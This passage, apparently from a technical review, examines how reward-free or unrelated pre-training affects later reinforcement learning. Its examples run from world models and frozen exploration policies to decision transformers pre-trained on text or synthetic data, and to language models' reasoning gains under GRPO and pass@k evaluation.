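| World model, no pre-training | 28.2 |
| World model, pre-trained by an earlier method (Plan2Explore) | 76.6 |
| The same, reusing only the useful parts | 83.1 |
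| The same, also planning with the model | 88.9 |
| The same, with a different intrinsic reward | 93.6 |

Most of the gain came from pre-training the world model, which added 48 points to the roughly 10 that the model added without pre-training. Selective reuse increased the gain further.

Rajeswar and colleagues also trained the same kind of agent from scratch for two million frames on each task. It beat their best pre-trained agent on nine of the twelve tasks, often narrowly, though on quadruped running it scored 904 to 642. As in the original benchmark, pre-training saves frames by sharing one period of exploration among several tasks.

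The test favours world models because the environment hardly changes between the two stages. When the researchers added delays, noise and changes to the robot's body in the second stage, pre-trained agents still did better than agents trained from scratch for the same 100,000 frames. An exploration policy can also be useful in a new place. In *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021), a policy pre-trained in one simulated apartment explored seven unfamiliar scenes more thoroughly than the baselines, though the experiment measured coverage, not task success.

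### Behaviour that fine-tuning erases

An agent may lose a useful exploration policy early in fine-tuning. For example, an agent that has learned to cross a series of rooms might find a small reward in the first one. Training then raises the value of staying there, and the agent stops visiting the later rooms. Because the same weights control its behaviour everywhere, updates for the first room also change what it would do in the others. The agent no longer collects the experience needed to correct those changes. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) identifies this as a cause of poor transfer, in which a network gets worse in the states it does not visit early in fine-tuning, including those it had handled well.

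Campos, Sprechmann and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, proposed keeping the pre-trained policy as a separate, frozen network. Their agents first explored Atari games for up to 16 billion frames. The intrinsic reward combined novelty over the agent's lifetime with novelty within the current episode, and since the second part resets each time, the reward never runs out. A new network then learned the game from its score, with access to the old policy in two ways:

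1. At random moments, the old policy takes over for a "flight" of n steps, with a probability proportional to 1/n². About 61 percent of flights last a single step, but 6 percent last ten or more and can carry the agent somewhere new.
2. The new agent has one extra action, "do what the old policy would do". It learns the value of this action like any other and can ignore it if it does not pay.

This raised the median score on 12 games from 196 to 368 percent of the human level. Removing either mechanism reduced the score to 224 percent. The agent used the extra action most early in training and less as its own policy improved. An agent whose random flights repeated one action did worse, so persistence alone does not explain the gain.

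In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very sparse, fine-tuning the pre-trained weights sped up early learning but led to a lower final score than keeping the pre-trained policy frozen and separate. Across the games, reusing the lower layers with a new output layer worked better than reusing the whole network. Campos and colleagues also changed the rules of two games to penalize the pre-trained policy's usual behavior, for instance by subtracting points for eating dots in Ms Pacman. In these games, starting from the pre-trained weights often lowered the final score, but the frozen policy still helped, even though it scored very little on its own.

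This seems to conflict with Rajeswar and colleagues' finding that a pre-trained policy is harmful when rewards are sparse, but the two studies used the policy differently. Rajeswar and colleagues used it as the starting point for the new policy and gave the agent only 100,000 frames to change it. Campos and colleagues used it as an occasional source of experience and allowed five billion frames on the game. Campos and colleagues' comparison doesn't count the frames spent exploring without reward, so it shows only that the agent needs less experience with reward.

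### How many tasks a set of skills can cover

A frozen policy offers a single way to explore. Skill learning is meant to provide many behaviours, in the hope that one will suit whatever task comes. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far this can succeed. They represent each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, ρ(s), and write the mutual information as the average distance of the skills from their own mean:

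I(s; z) = average over skills z of KL( ρ(s | z) ‖ ρ(s) )

KL is the divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues used to compare policies, applied here to visited states, and z now stands for a skill. Maximising this quantity selects skills as far from the average as possible. Each is the best policy for some reward that depends only on the state. But all the selected skills must be equally far from the average, and each added skill further constrains where that average can lie. Unless extra skills happen to be at exactly the same distance, there can be no more distinct skills than states, and adding more labels only produces duplicates. With nine states and five actions, that means at most nine skills, while up to 5⁹ policies, or about two million, could each be best for some reward.

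The average over the skills is more useful because, among all starting distributions over states, it minimises the worst-case cost of adapting to an unknown reward. This cost combines lost reward with the KL divergence from the starting distribution. In the room with the lamp, ignoring walking time, any policy that stays in one cell has a KL divergence of log 9, or 2.2, from an even distribution over the nine cells. If the agent instead starts by spending 92 percent of its time at the lamp and 1 percent in each other cell, the divergence is 4.6 for each of the eight policies that stay in a cell away from the lamp.

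This guarantee applies to an idealised learner that can adjust its state distribution directly. A real agent changes its network weights and has to discover how they affect which states it visits. Eysenbach and colleagues call their model of adaptation "somewhat unrealistic". URLB's poor results for skill methods are therefore compatible with the theorem.

### One model for many rewards

Behavioural foundation models replace the fixed list of skills with a continuous family of policies. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines such a model as an agent that trains on reward-free data from one environment and can then produce a nearly optimal policy for any of a broad family of rewards, with no further learning or planning. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common design:

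1. Learn features φ(s) of each state, and treat every vector z as a possible task with reward φ(s)ᵀz.
2. Learn successor features ψ(s, a, z), the discounted sum of the features the agent will meet if it takes action a and then follows the policy for task z. The value of the action is ψ(s, a, z)ᵀz.
3. Train one policy that takes z as an input and chooses actions of high value.
4. When a real task arrives, collect some states with their rewards r and find the z that minimises Σ (r − φ(s)ᵀz)². Run the policy with that z.

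The same paper points out that the usual name, "zero-shot reinforcement learning", is misleading because the agent needs examples of the reward before it can act well.

The method also works only for rewards that the features can express. Take four cells in a square, with one feature for being in the top row and another for being in the right column. If only the top right cell has a reward of 1, least squares gives z = (⅓, ⅓). The predicted reward is ⅔ in the top right cell and at most ⅓ elsewhere, so the agent goes to the correct cell. If instead only the top left and bottom right cells have a reward of 1, least squares gives the same z. The agent again goes to the top right cell, where the reward is now 0.

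In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved a general form of this limit for forward-backward representations, a leading version of the approach. These representations use the product of two learned vectors to approximate how often the agent will later reach a given state and action. An exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions, which is 45 for the room with the lamp and infinitely many for a robot with continuous movements. With fewer dimensions, there are always rewards for which the estimated values are wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

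Training is also difficult because the vectors depend on the policy and the policy depends on the vectors. In a test with only three states, the standard method had not converged after 100,000 training steps. Zheng and colleagues avoided this circularity by learning the vectors for one fixed policy, the one that had collected the data, and then improving on that policy once. This raised the average zero-shot score from 246 to 645 on the quadruped but lowered it slightly on the walker, from 400 to 379. None of the seven methods they compared was best in all ten domains. A single improvement may also be too little when the best behaviour is very different from the behaviour in the data.

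*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) tries to choose a better task vector, z. It notes that fitting the reward across all states can describe the few high-reward states badly, and it adjusts z to bring the policy closer to the best one. The range of the original data still matters. *BFM-Zero* (2025) controls a humanoid robot and can adapt to new tasks from a little extra experience. It builds on a method that keeps its policies close to recorded human motion, which supplies information about useful behaviour that reward-free exploration would have to discover.

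### From recorded behaviour to learning online

Much recent robotics research also pre-trains a policy to imitate recorded demonstrations and then improves it by reinforcement learning. These policies do not explore during pre-training, so they may rarely try some of the actions that later training needs to reward. Wagenmaker and colleagues measure this with a coverage parameter γ, where the policy may need 1/γ times as many attempts as the demonstrator to produce a given action. *TMRL* (2026) changed pre-training to broaden the range of actions, which raised success on unseen tasks above ordinary imitation and improved later reinforcement learning.

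Longer pre-training can narrow a policy's range of actions. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) measured the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds and found that it declined late in pre-training. An earlier version of the policy, chosen by weighing its range of actions against its reliability, could give reinforcement learning a better start even when the whole policy was fine-tuned. In one set of manipulation tasks, the critic also needed up to a million steps of preparation before fine-tuning, and learning slowed or stalled when it had fewer. A policy learned by imitation has no critic suited to the new reward, and Rajeswar and colleagues' agents similarly had to learn their critic from scratch.

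## Pre-training on unrelated or synthetic data before control tasks

Laskin and colleagues' agents explored the environment where they later faced a task, so they could reuse what they had learned about how their bodies move. Kadavath and colleagues' photographs were less closely related to control, but they still contained edges and objects. An encyclopedia or a string of random symbols contains nothing about a robot's joints. If pre-training on such data still helps a network control a robot, the network must have gained something more general, which could be a way of processing sequences or merely weights that are easier to train.

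### Control as sequence prediction

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot try out actions. The decision transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, treats this as a prediction problem. It represents each episode as a sequence R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …, where s is a state, a is an action and R is the return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end. If the rewards in an episode are 1, 0 and 2, the returns-to-go are 3, 2 and 2. The network is trained by supervised learning to predict each recorded action from everything before it, including the returns-to-go. To control a robot, the user enters a high return-to-go, and the network produces the actions that usually went with such a return.

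The network is a Transformer, like most language models. Its attention layers let each position in the sequence use information from earlier positions, and its feed-forward layers process each position separately. Researchers can therefore train it on text first, then replace the input and output layers and continue training on robot data.

### Text before robots

Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested pre-training on unrelated data using nine sets of recordings from three simulated robots, with scores scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert. A decision transformer without pre-training averaged 74.7. A network of the same size pre-trained on Wikipedia averaged 78.3, and the much larger language model GPT-2 averaged 80.1. A similar network pre-trained to predict images pixel by pixel (iGPT) averaged 3.7. The small Wikipedia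 network finished training in 36 to 48 minutes, while the decision transformer took about three hours.

The baseline was weak, however. Reid and colleagues copied its scores from the original paper and timed their own code against the original authors' code. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated the comparison on 12 datasets, with 20 random seeds instead of three. Pre-training on Wikipedia raised the average final score from 67.7 to 69.9. The pre-trained network needed 13,200 updates to reach 90 percent of the baseline's final score, while the baseline needed 14,100, so most of the earlier speed advantage had disappeared.

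Reid and colleagues also froze the pre-trained blocks and trained only the input and output layers. Scores fell by 19 to 39 percent, so the weights learned from text still needed further training on the robot tasks.

### What the text-trained network reuses

Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, compared GPT-2 with a randomly initialized network of the same architecture and a network pre-trained on images. On the hopper, a one-legged robot, GPT-2 scored 79.5 and the randomly initialized network scored 67.7. Their scores differed by at most 0.2 points on each of the other two robots. The image-trained network scored below 5 on all three.

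Reid and colleagues had suggested that language resembles sequences of actions more than images do. Takagi traced part of the difference between text and image pre-training to gradient clipping, which scales down an update when its overall size exceeds a limit. In the image-trained network, two sets of parameters in the first normalisation layer had such large gradients that clipping shrank the updates to all the others. Without clipping, the network predicted the recorded actions more accurately, but its returns barely improved over ten passes of training. The main cause of its failure remains unknown, so the contrast between text and images is poor evidence that text teaches anything relevant to control.

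Takagi then looked for what GPT-2 had reused. GPT-2's internal activity changed a great deal during fine-tuning, and by one estimate this activity carried less information about the robot data than the random network's did. This counts against the idea that GPT-2 reused its old features or fitted the data more closely. Most of its weights, however, changed little.

In a further test, the networks received only the current time step. GPT-2 still scored 81.3 on the hopper, averaged over two seeds, while the random network scored −0.3. Takagi also transplanted GPT-2's blocks into a random network, one block at a time, and eleven of the twelve sped up learning on the hopper.

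Takagi concludes that text had given the network "context-like information". That is hard to accept as an explanation of the first test, because Wikipedia contains no information about where the hopper was a moment ago. Both networks received the same input and one failed to learn from it, which looks more like a difference in how easily they train. The transplants also support this explanation. If almost any block helps, the benefit probably comes from something the blocks have in common, such as the size of their weights, and Takagi did not test for that. However, gradients from different examples conflicted more in GPT-2 than in the random network, which should make GPT-2 harder to train. Each experiment used only one or two seeds, so neither explanation is well established.

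### Random sequences instead of text

*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* replaced text with sequences from a Markov chain, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The chain had 100 symbols and random transition probabilities. The researchers also tried sequences of independent symbols, for which the best possible prediction gives all 100 symbols the same probability. The table shows average final scores over the 12 datasets.

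| Pre-training | Total updates, including pre-training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 67.7 |
| None, with longer training on the task | 180,000 | 70.7 |
| Wikipedia | 180,000 | 69.9 |
| Markov chain | 120,000 | 73.6 |
| Markov chain, almost deterministic | 120,000 | 71.7 |
| Independent random symbols | 120,000 | 71.3 |
| Markov chain, very short pre-training | 101,000 | 70.5 |

Knowledge of language cannot explain the gain, since meaningless sequences produced a larger one. Long-range structure cannot explain it either, because chains in which each symbol depended on the previous five did slightly worse (71.8) than the simple chain. Training longer on the task helped more than pre-training on Wikipedia but less than pre-training on the Markov chain, so the synthetic data did more than reduce the number of updates needed.

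The gain was uneven across datasets. Almost half of the average gain came from two of the three hopper datasets. Pre-training made almost no difference on the four datasets recorded only from partly trained agents.

A second experiment shows that attention is not necessary for such a gain. It used conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that estimates action values, with networks that had only ordinary feed-forward layers. The researchers pre-trained the value network to predict the next state in a randomly generated environment, then trained it on the robot data. The average score rose from 78.0 to 84.9, while 100,000 extra updates without pre-training gave no improvement. Pre-training on independent random states raised the score to 83.7, although the network had no useful features to learn from them, since the best possible prediction is the average state regardless of the input.

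For each kind of pre-training, all the CQL networks started from the same pre-trained network, so the 20 seeds measure only the variation in later training. But pre-training with other numbers of states and other degrees of randomness also helped, so a lucky starting network is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suspect that pre-training makes later optimisation smoother.

### Transplanting attention and feed-forward layers

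Experiments that pre-train on procedural data (data generated by simple algorithms) give better evidence about where in the network the inherited structure is located. Nearly all of them then train the network with supervised learning to predict correct answers or the next symbol, so they do not show how that structure would affect learning from reward.

Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, pre-trained two-layer Transformers on tasks such as copying a sequence or completing nested brackets. After "( [ { }", for instance, only the square bracket can be closed next, so the network has to find the most recent bracket still open. They then copied all the weights, only those of the attention layers, or only those of the feed-forward layers into a new network, and trained the whole network on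 a different task.

One of these was a recall task, in which the network reads 30 marker-value pairs and must return the value for a given marker. A network with random weights got 11.3 percent right. The table gives the accuracy after each kind of transplant, averaged over ten seeds.

| Pre-training task | All weights (%) | Attention only (%) | Feed-forward only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets, four types | 98.3 | 11.6 | 8.7 |
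| Tracking the contents of a stack | 55.2 | 98.9 | 7.1 |
| Copying a sequence | 18.8 | 99.0 | 7.0 |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9 | 88.9 | 8.3 |
| Predicting a cellular automaton | 10.5 | 11.6 | 8.7 |

(A cellular automaton is a row of cells that repeatedly change according to the states of their neighbours.)

After pre-training on copying, the attention layers evidently contained something very useful for recall, but the rest of the network prevented its use. Shinnick and colleagues attribute this to the feed-forward layers. The partial transplants also replaced the embeddings of symbols and positions, so those could be partly responsible. In the network pre-trained on brackets, neither the attention layers nor the feed-forward layers helped without the rest of the network, so useful structure is not always confined to one type of layer.

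To test whether the size of the weights alone could explain the benefit, the team shuffled the weights within each layer, a control similar to Erhan and colleagues' resampled weights. Shuffling removed most of the benefit for recall and addition, but part of it survived for sorting and for predicting words in simple stories, so size explains some of the gain on those tasks.

The inherited structure could also reduce accuracy. Randomly initialized networks sorted numbers with 82.7 percent accuracy, compared with 19.9 percent for networks that took all their weights from the copying task. Networks pre-trained on eight types of nested bracket reached 98.7 percent.

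Shinnick and colleagues found that layers trained in different networks could work together. Attention layers trained to remove duplicates gave 88.9 percent on recall but only 54.4 percent on adding numbers written in reverse, where a randomly initialized network averaged 76.4 percent. Combining them with feed-forward layers trained on the cellular automaton raised the scores to 94.4 and 82.9 percent. The combination clearly avoided the harm to addition, but it may not have improved on random initialization, because the random network's addition scores varied widely between seeds.

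In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) also found that neither sharper attention nor symbol frequencies alone explained the benefit. Pre-trained networks concentrate their attention on a few positions, but training networks with a penalty that sharpened attention did not reproduce the benefit, so it matters which positions the network attends to. Shuffling the symbols within each pre-training sequence, which preserves their frequencies but destroys their order, reduced performance to that of random networks.

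### Larger models and other kinds of data

In models with up to 1.3 billion weights, Jiang and colleagues found that a small amount of procedural data before ordinary training let the network reach the same error with 55 percent of the usual web text, 67 percent of the code or 86 percent of the mathematics. Attention layers accounted for more of the benefit for pure code, and feed-forward layers for natural language. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) report a similar saving of a third of the training tokens for a model with a billion weights. They also found that attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) formed during training on artificial languages remained crucial to performance on grammar tests after a much longer second stage of training.

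Such savings may not be reliable. According to *What Survives the Reset* (2026), the gain from artificial languages did not consistently persist across model sizes, languages and ways of splitting text into tokens, and this kind of pre-training does no better than spending the same computation on natural language. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, found the opposite with data from cellular automata whose rules are neural networks. Training first on 164 million tokens of this data improved later language modelling by up to 6 percent and outperformed training first on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

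The same kind of data gave no significant benefit in *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), where networks were later trained to predict molecular properties. Bracket sequences did help, and transferring only the attention layers preserved most of that benefit. Too much procedural pre-training reduced the benefit, but the decline was slower when the feed-forward layers were not transferred. Part of the harm from long pre-training therefore seems to come from those layers, which fits the failed transfer from copying to recall.

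### A better starting point or an inherited mechanism

Removing the order from pre-training sequences eliminated the benefit for Jiang and colleagues' algorithmic tasks but left most of it in the robot tasks. There, independent random symbols still produced about 60 percent of the decision transformer's gain, and independent random states produced over 80 percent of CQL's. The almost deterministic Markov chain, which had the most structure to learn, did barely better than independent symbols. For these robots, the sceptical view that pre-training only supplies a better-conditioned starting point is more convincing.

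The difference is probably due to the later tasks. Recall depends on looking up an earlier item, so a network that already has a lookup mechanism from pre-training has a large advantage. Controlling the simulated robots takes little memory. Reid and colleagues' pre-trained network did no better with 60 time steps of context than with 20, and Takagi's GPT-2 did about as well with only one time step. A learned way of using context would help little there, whereas weights that are easy to train could help on almost any task. A fairer test of inherited mechanisms would be a control task in which the agent has to act on something it saw much earlier.

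It is also unclear what makes the starting point better. None of the three control studies shuffled the pre-trained weights within each layer before training on the robots, so the size of the weights could still explain much of the gain.

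## Language models: next-token pre-training and later reinforcement learning

Pre-training on Wikipedia gave simulated robots little that they could use. But when the later task is solving maths problems or writing programs, the pre-training text can contain millions of worked examples of that task.

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text by assigning a probability to every possible token at each position. As in Xu and Barak's position training, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, which here is the token that came next. If a web page reads "three boxes hold four pens each, which makes 12 pens", the model can reduce its error at "12" by learning to multiply or by memorising the sentence. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue any text but has not been separately trained to follow instructions.

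The next-token objective is task-agnostic because it uses no reward and applies equally to a recipe and a proof, but the training text may not be task-agnostic. If the text includes solved problems like those in the later task, the model has in effect already been trained on labels for that task.

### Rewards from checked answers

The reinforcement learning stage often uses problems whose answers a program can check. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the usual setup in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a checker returns a reward of 1 if the answer is correct or the model's code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the average reward.

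A common algorithm for this, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same problem. One update could go as follows:

1. The model samples eight answers to "What is 17 × 6?" Two of them end in 102 and earn 1, and the other six earn 0.
2. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which is 1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one.
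3. Gradient descent raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. A faulty step in a right answer gets the same credit as a good one.
4. A limit keeps the update small. If the limit is 20 percent, a token that had a probability of 0.30 brings no further gain above 0.36 in a right answer, or below 0.24 in a wrong one.

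If all eight answers are wrong, their rewards all equal the average and the problem has no effect on the weights. A base model that is right 20 percent of the time produces at least one right answer in 83 percent of groups of eight, but one that is right 1 percent of the time does so in only 8 percent. Pre-training therefore largely determines which problems the model can learn from. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm that several of the studies below use, estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group average.

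### Why a Qwen model improved and a Llama model stalled

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave identical reinforcement learning to two base models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Each has about three billion weights. The task was Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the problems and Llama about 30 percent.

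The researchers looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking results, abandoning a failing approach (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before reinforcement learning, and its checking and backtracking increased as its score rose. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone cannot show that the habits mattered.

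Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed the habits directly by briefly fine-tuning ("priming") Llama before reinforcement learning. They used Countdown solutions that another model had written to display chosen habits. In another experiment, they continued Llama's pre-training on general mathematical web text.

| Llama's preparation | Countdown score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
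| Solutions showing all four habits | At or above Qwen's level |
| Solutions showing all four habits but reaching wrong answers | Same as with right answers |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text of matching length | About 30–35% |
| Mathematical web text rich in the habits | Comparable to Qwen |
| Mathematical web text with few of the habits | Limited improvement |

The placeholder control rules out longer answers as the explanation, and the wrong-answer control rules out knowledge of correct solutions. Priming used Countdown problems, so it was not task-agnostic. The web text was closer to task-agnostic because it was not about Countdown. Its two versions had 8.3 million tokens each, and the researchers used the same model to rewrite both as questions, thoughts and answers. Documents rich in checking and backtracking may differ from others in ways the researchers did not control, but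 the results are still good evidence that the content of pre-training can determine whether later reinforcement learning works.

As reinforcement learning went on, models primed with all four habits used more checking and backtracking, and less subgoal setting and backward reasoning. Priming could also do harm, as when Qwen stopped using the habits it had started with after being primed with empty reasoning.

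### More mathematics before the rewards

Countdown needs search but little mathematical knowledge. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two base models on ordinary maths problems and again found that Qwen improved while Llama hardly did. Llama's answers typically began with an empty answer box and then repeated themselves until they reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Llama got worse.

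The researchers tried to repair Llama by mid-training, a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning that continues next-token prediction on selected data. They trained copies of Llama on different sets of 20 billion tokens, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each. A higher-quality collection of mathematical web pages led to large gains, while a lower-quality one led to marginal gains and the same endless repetition. Adding long worked solutions with self-correction raised scores further but made reinforcement learning unstable, with sudden drops in performance. Raising the limit on answer length in stages, from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, largely fixed the instability.

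Some of the benefit did not show until the reward stage. Copies with 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training scored about the same as base models, but the copy with 100 billion did better after reinforcement learning. An ordinary test of a base model can therefore miss part of what pre-training has contributed. (More is not always better, since overtrained models can be harder to fine-tune.)

The final recipe trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, and then on 20 billion more that included many worked solutions. Three versions of the model used different kinds of worked solutions. Before reinforcement learning, the version trained on long solutions scored 25.8 percent on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 7.4 percent for the original Llama. The long-solution version matched Qwen after reinforcement learning.

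This recipe used about 26,000 times as many tokens as Gandhi and colleagues' web text. Perhaps a few habits are enough for a puzzle, while broader mathematics also requires knowledge that reinforcement learning can't supply. But the larger experiment is weaker evidence about task-agnostic training, because Wang and colleagues found that worked solutions helped more when they resembled the later tests, and chose their data accordingly.

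*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared adding relevant text with enlarging the network, starting from a model with one billion weights pre-trained on 50 billion tokens. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics increased the later gain from reinforcement learning more than quadrupling the number of weights did. The larger network mainly scored better before reinforcement learning began. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained chess models first to predict human moves and then from reward. Pre-training determined part of the level that reinforcement learning could reach, and the amount of pre-training data affected how fast the models improved.

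### Models trained from scratch on known text

The makers of Qwen and Llama do not publish all their training data. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by pre-training its own models, with 150 million or one billion weights, on public data. Besides general mathematical text, the mixtures contained up to three sets of worked problems in recognisable formats. TinyGSM has solutions in one style of Python code, OpenMathInstruct1 in another style of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 in ordinary language. The format of each answer therefore showed which set the model was imitating. The researchers then used PPO to train the models on GSM8K problems.

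Within one pass through the problems, a model usually dropped all formats but one, and its accuracy rose most during that change. In most runs, it settled on the format that had been most accurate at the start. A small model pre-trained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 at first wrote 62 percent of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 percent in the TinyGSM format, but it switched almost entirely to TinyGSM, where its answers were more accurate. A model that had seen eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 began with a similar split, and its TinyGSM answers were also more accurate, but it settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and its final accuracy was lower.

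These two models used the answer formats in similar proportions before reinforcement learning and had the same training afterward, so their different outcomes suggest a difference in the weights that was not visible in their initial mix of formats. This is consistent with an inherited inductive bias, although with only two runs the difference could be due to chance. Network size also mattered. After pre-training on all three sets, the small model settled on TinyGSM's code, while the large one settled on ordinary language, which had initially been its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM's.

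Choosing a format explains only part of the improvement. A small model pre-trained on TinyGSM alone had only one format to use and still improved. The large models also improved on MATH500, although their rewards came only from the easier GSM8K problems.

| Worked problems in pre-training | MATH500 before reinforcement learning (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| TinyGSM, four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6 | 12.6 |
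| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4 | 43.6 |
| All three | 33.4 | 43.8 |

Reinforcement learning added between 4 and 10 points. Including OpenMathInstruct2 in pre-training added about 25 points or more before reinforcement learning began, and the models trained on it also gained the most afterwards. OpenMathInstruct2 was generated from the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, so these models had already been trained on solutions to very similar problems. This experiment therefore applied a task-agnostic objective, next-token prediction, to text that clearly was not task-agnostic.

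### Pass@k and the case for selection

If reinforcement learning mostly picks one of the formats a model already has, it may not add any abilities. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first in 30 percent of attempts and the second in 2 percent. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 0.16 to 0.45, but the base model scores higher when each model gets seven or more attempts per problem. At 128 attempts, the base model scores 0.96 and the trained model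 0.50.

Yue and colleagues found this crossing of the curves throughout their tests of maths, programming and visual problems. They compared published reinforcement-trained models with their starting models, including Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, the 32-billion-weight starting model was about 9 percent ahead at 128 attempts. In the researchers' own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 steadily fell.

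Some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses, since a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests. They also reported that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked only two problems, so this evidence is weak.

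A loss of variety explains some of the reversal. When the researchers made the trained model's sampling more random, to match the base model's variety, it did slightly better but still trailed the base model. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave nearly the same result. But fine-tuning a base model on solutions written by a stronger model improved results at both few and many attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is limited by what the base model can already do, while a model can learn something new from a stronger teacher.

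How much this conclusion matters depends on what counts as an ability. A base model that is right once in a hundred attempts has a pass@256 of 92 percent, but it is useless to someone who cannot check 256 answers. For that person, reinforcement learning does add an ability. Pass@k better answers the narrower question of whether the solution was already among the model's likely outputs after pre-training.

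### The case for new abilities

Several replies argue that Yue and colleagues tested tasks that pre-training had already covered well, or models that had not trained for long enough. The best-known study of prolonged training is ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025). According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL argues that long reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model never solved, even with extensive sampling. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak.

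Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested the first reply by controlling everything the models had read. They pre-trained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems. Each pre-training problem required 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, and the number of operations set its difficulty. A two-operation problem might say that a zoo has three lions and twice as many elephants, and ask for the total. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which excluded lucky guesses.

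On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. The base model occasionally solved problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost never solved those with 15 to 20, but reinforcement learning on the 11-to-14 range raised pass@128 on both, by up to 42 percent. Training on easier or harder problems worked less well. Reinforcement learning apparently needs problems that the model solves on some attempts and fails on others, which are also the problems where a group of sampled answers in GRPO gives the most information.

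A second experiment varied how much of the pre-training data used a particular setting, such as schools instead of zoos. Pre-training included only two-operation problems in the rarer setting but problems of every length in the common one. Reinforcement learning then used problems from both settings. When the rare setting made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pre-training data, the model failed to transfer its skills to that setting. With 1 percent, it learned to solve even 20-operation problems there. One percent of such a corpus is still roughly 100 million tokens, so the model had trained on many examples from the rare setting.

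Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed computing budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning. Combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percent on the hardest problems. For problems just beyond the pre-training range, using most of the budget for mid-training and a little for reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1. For the hardest problems, it helped to use most of the budget for reinforcement learning.

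By selecting among steps the base model can already perform, reinforcement learning can produce an ability that counts as new under the pass@k test. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 60 percent of the time. It will complete the solution about once in 27,000 attempts, so it has about a 4 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. If reinforcement learning on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 95 percent, the model will complete the solution in 36 percent of attempts.

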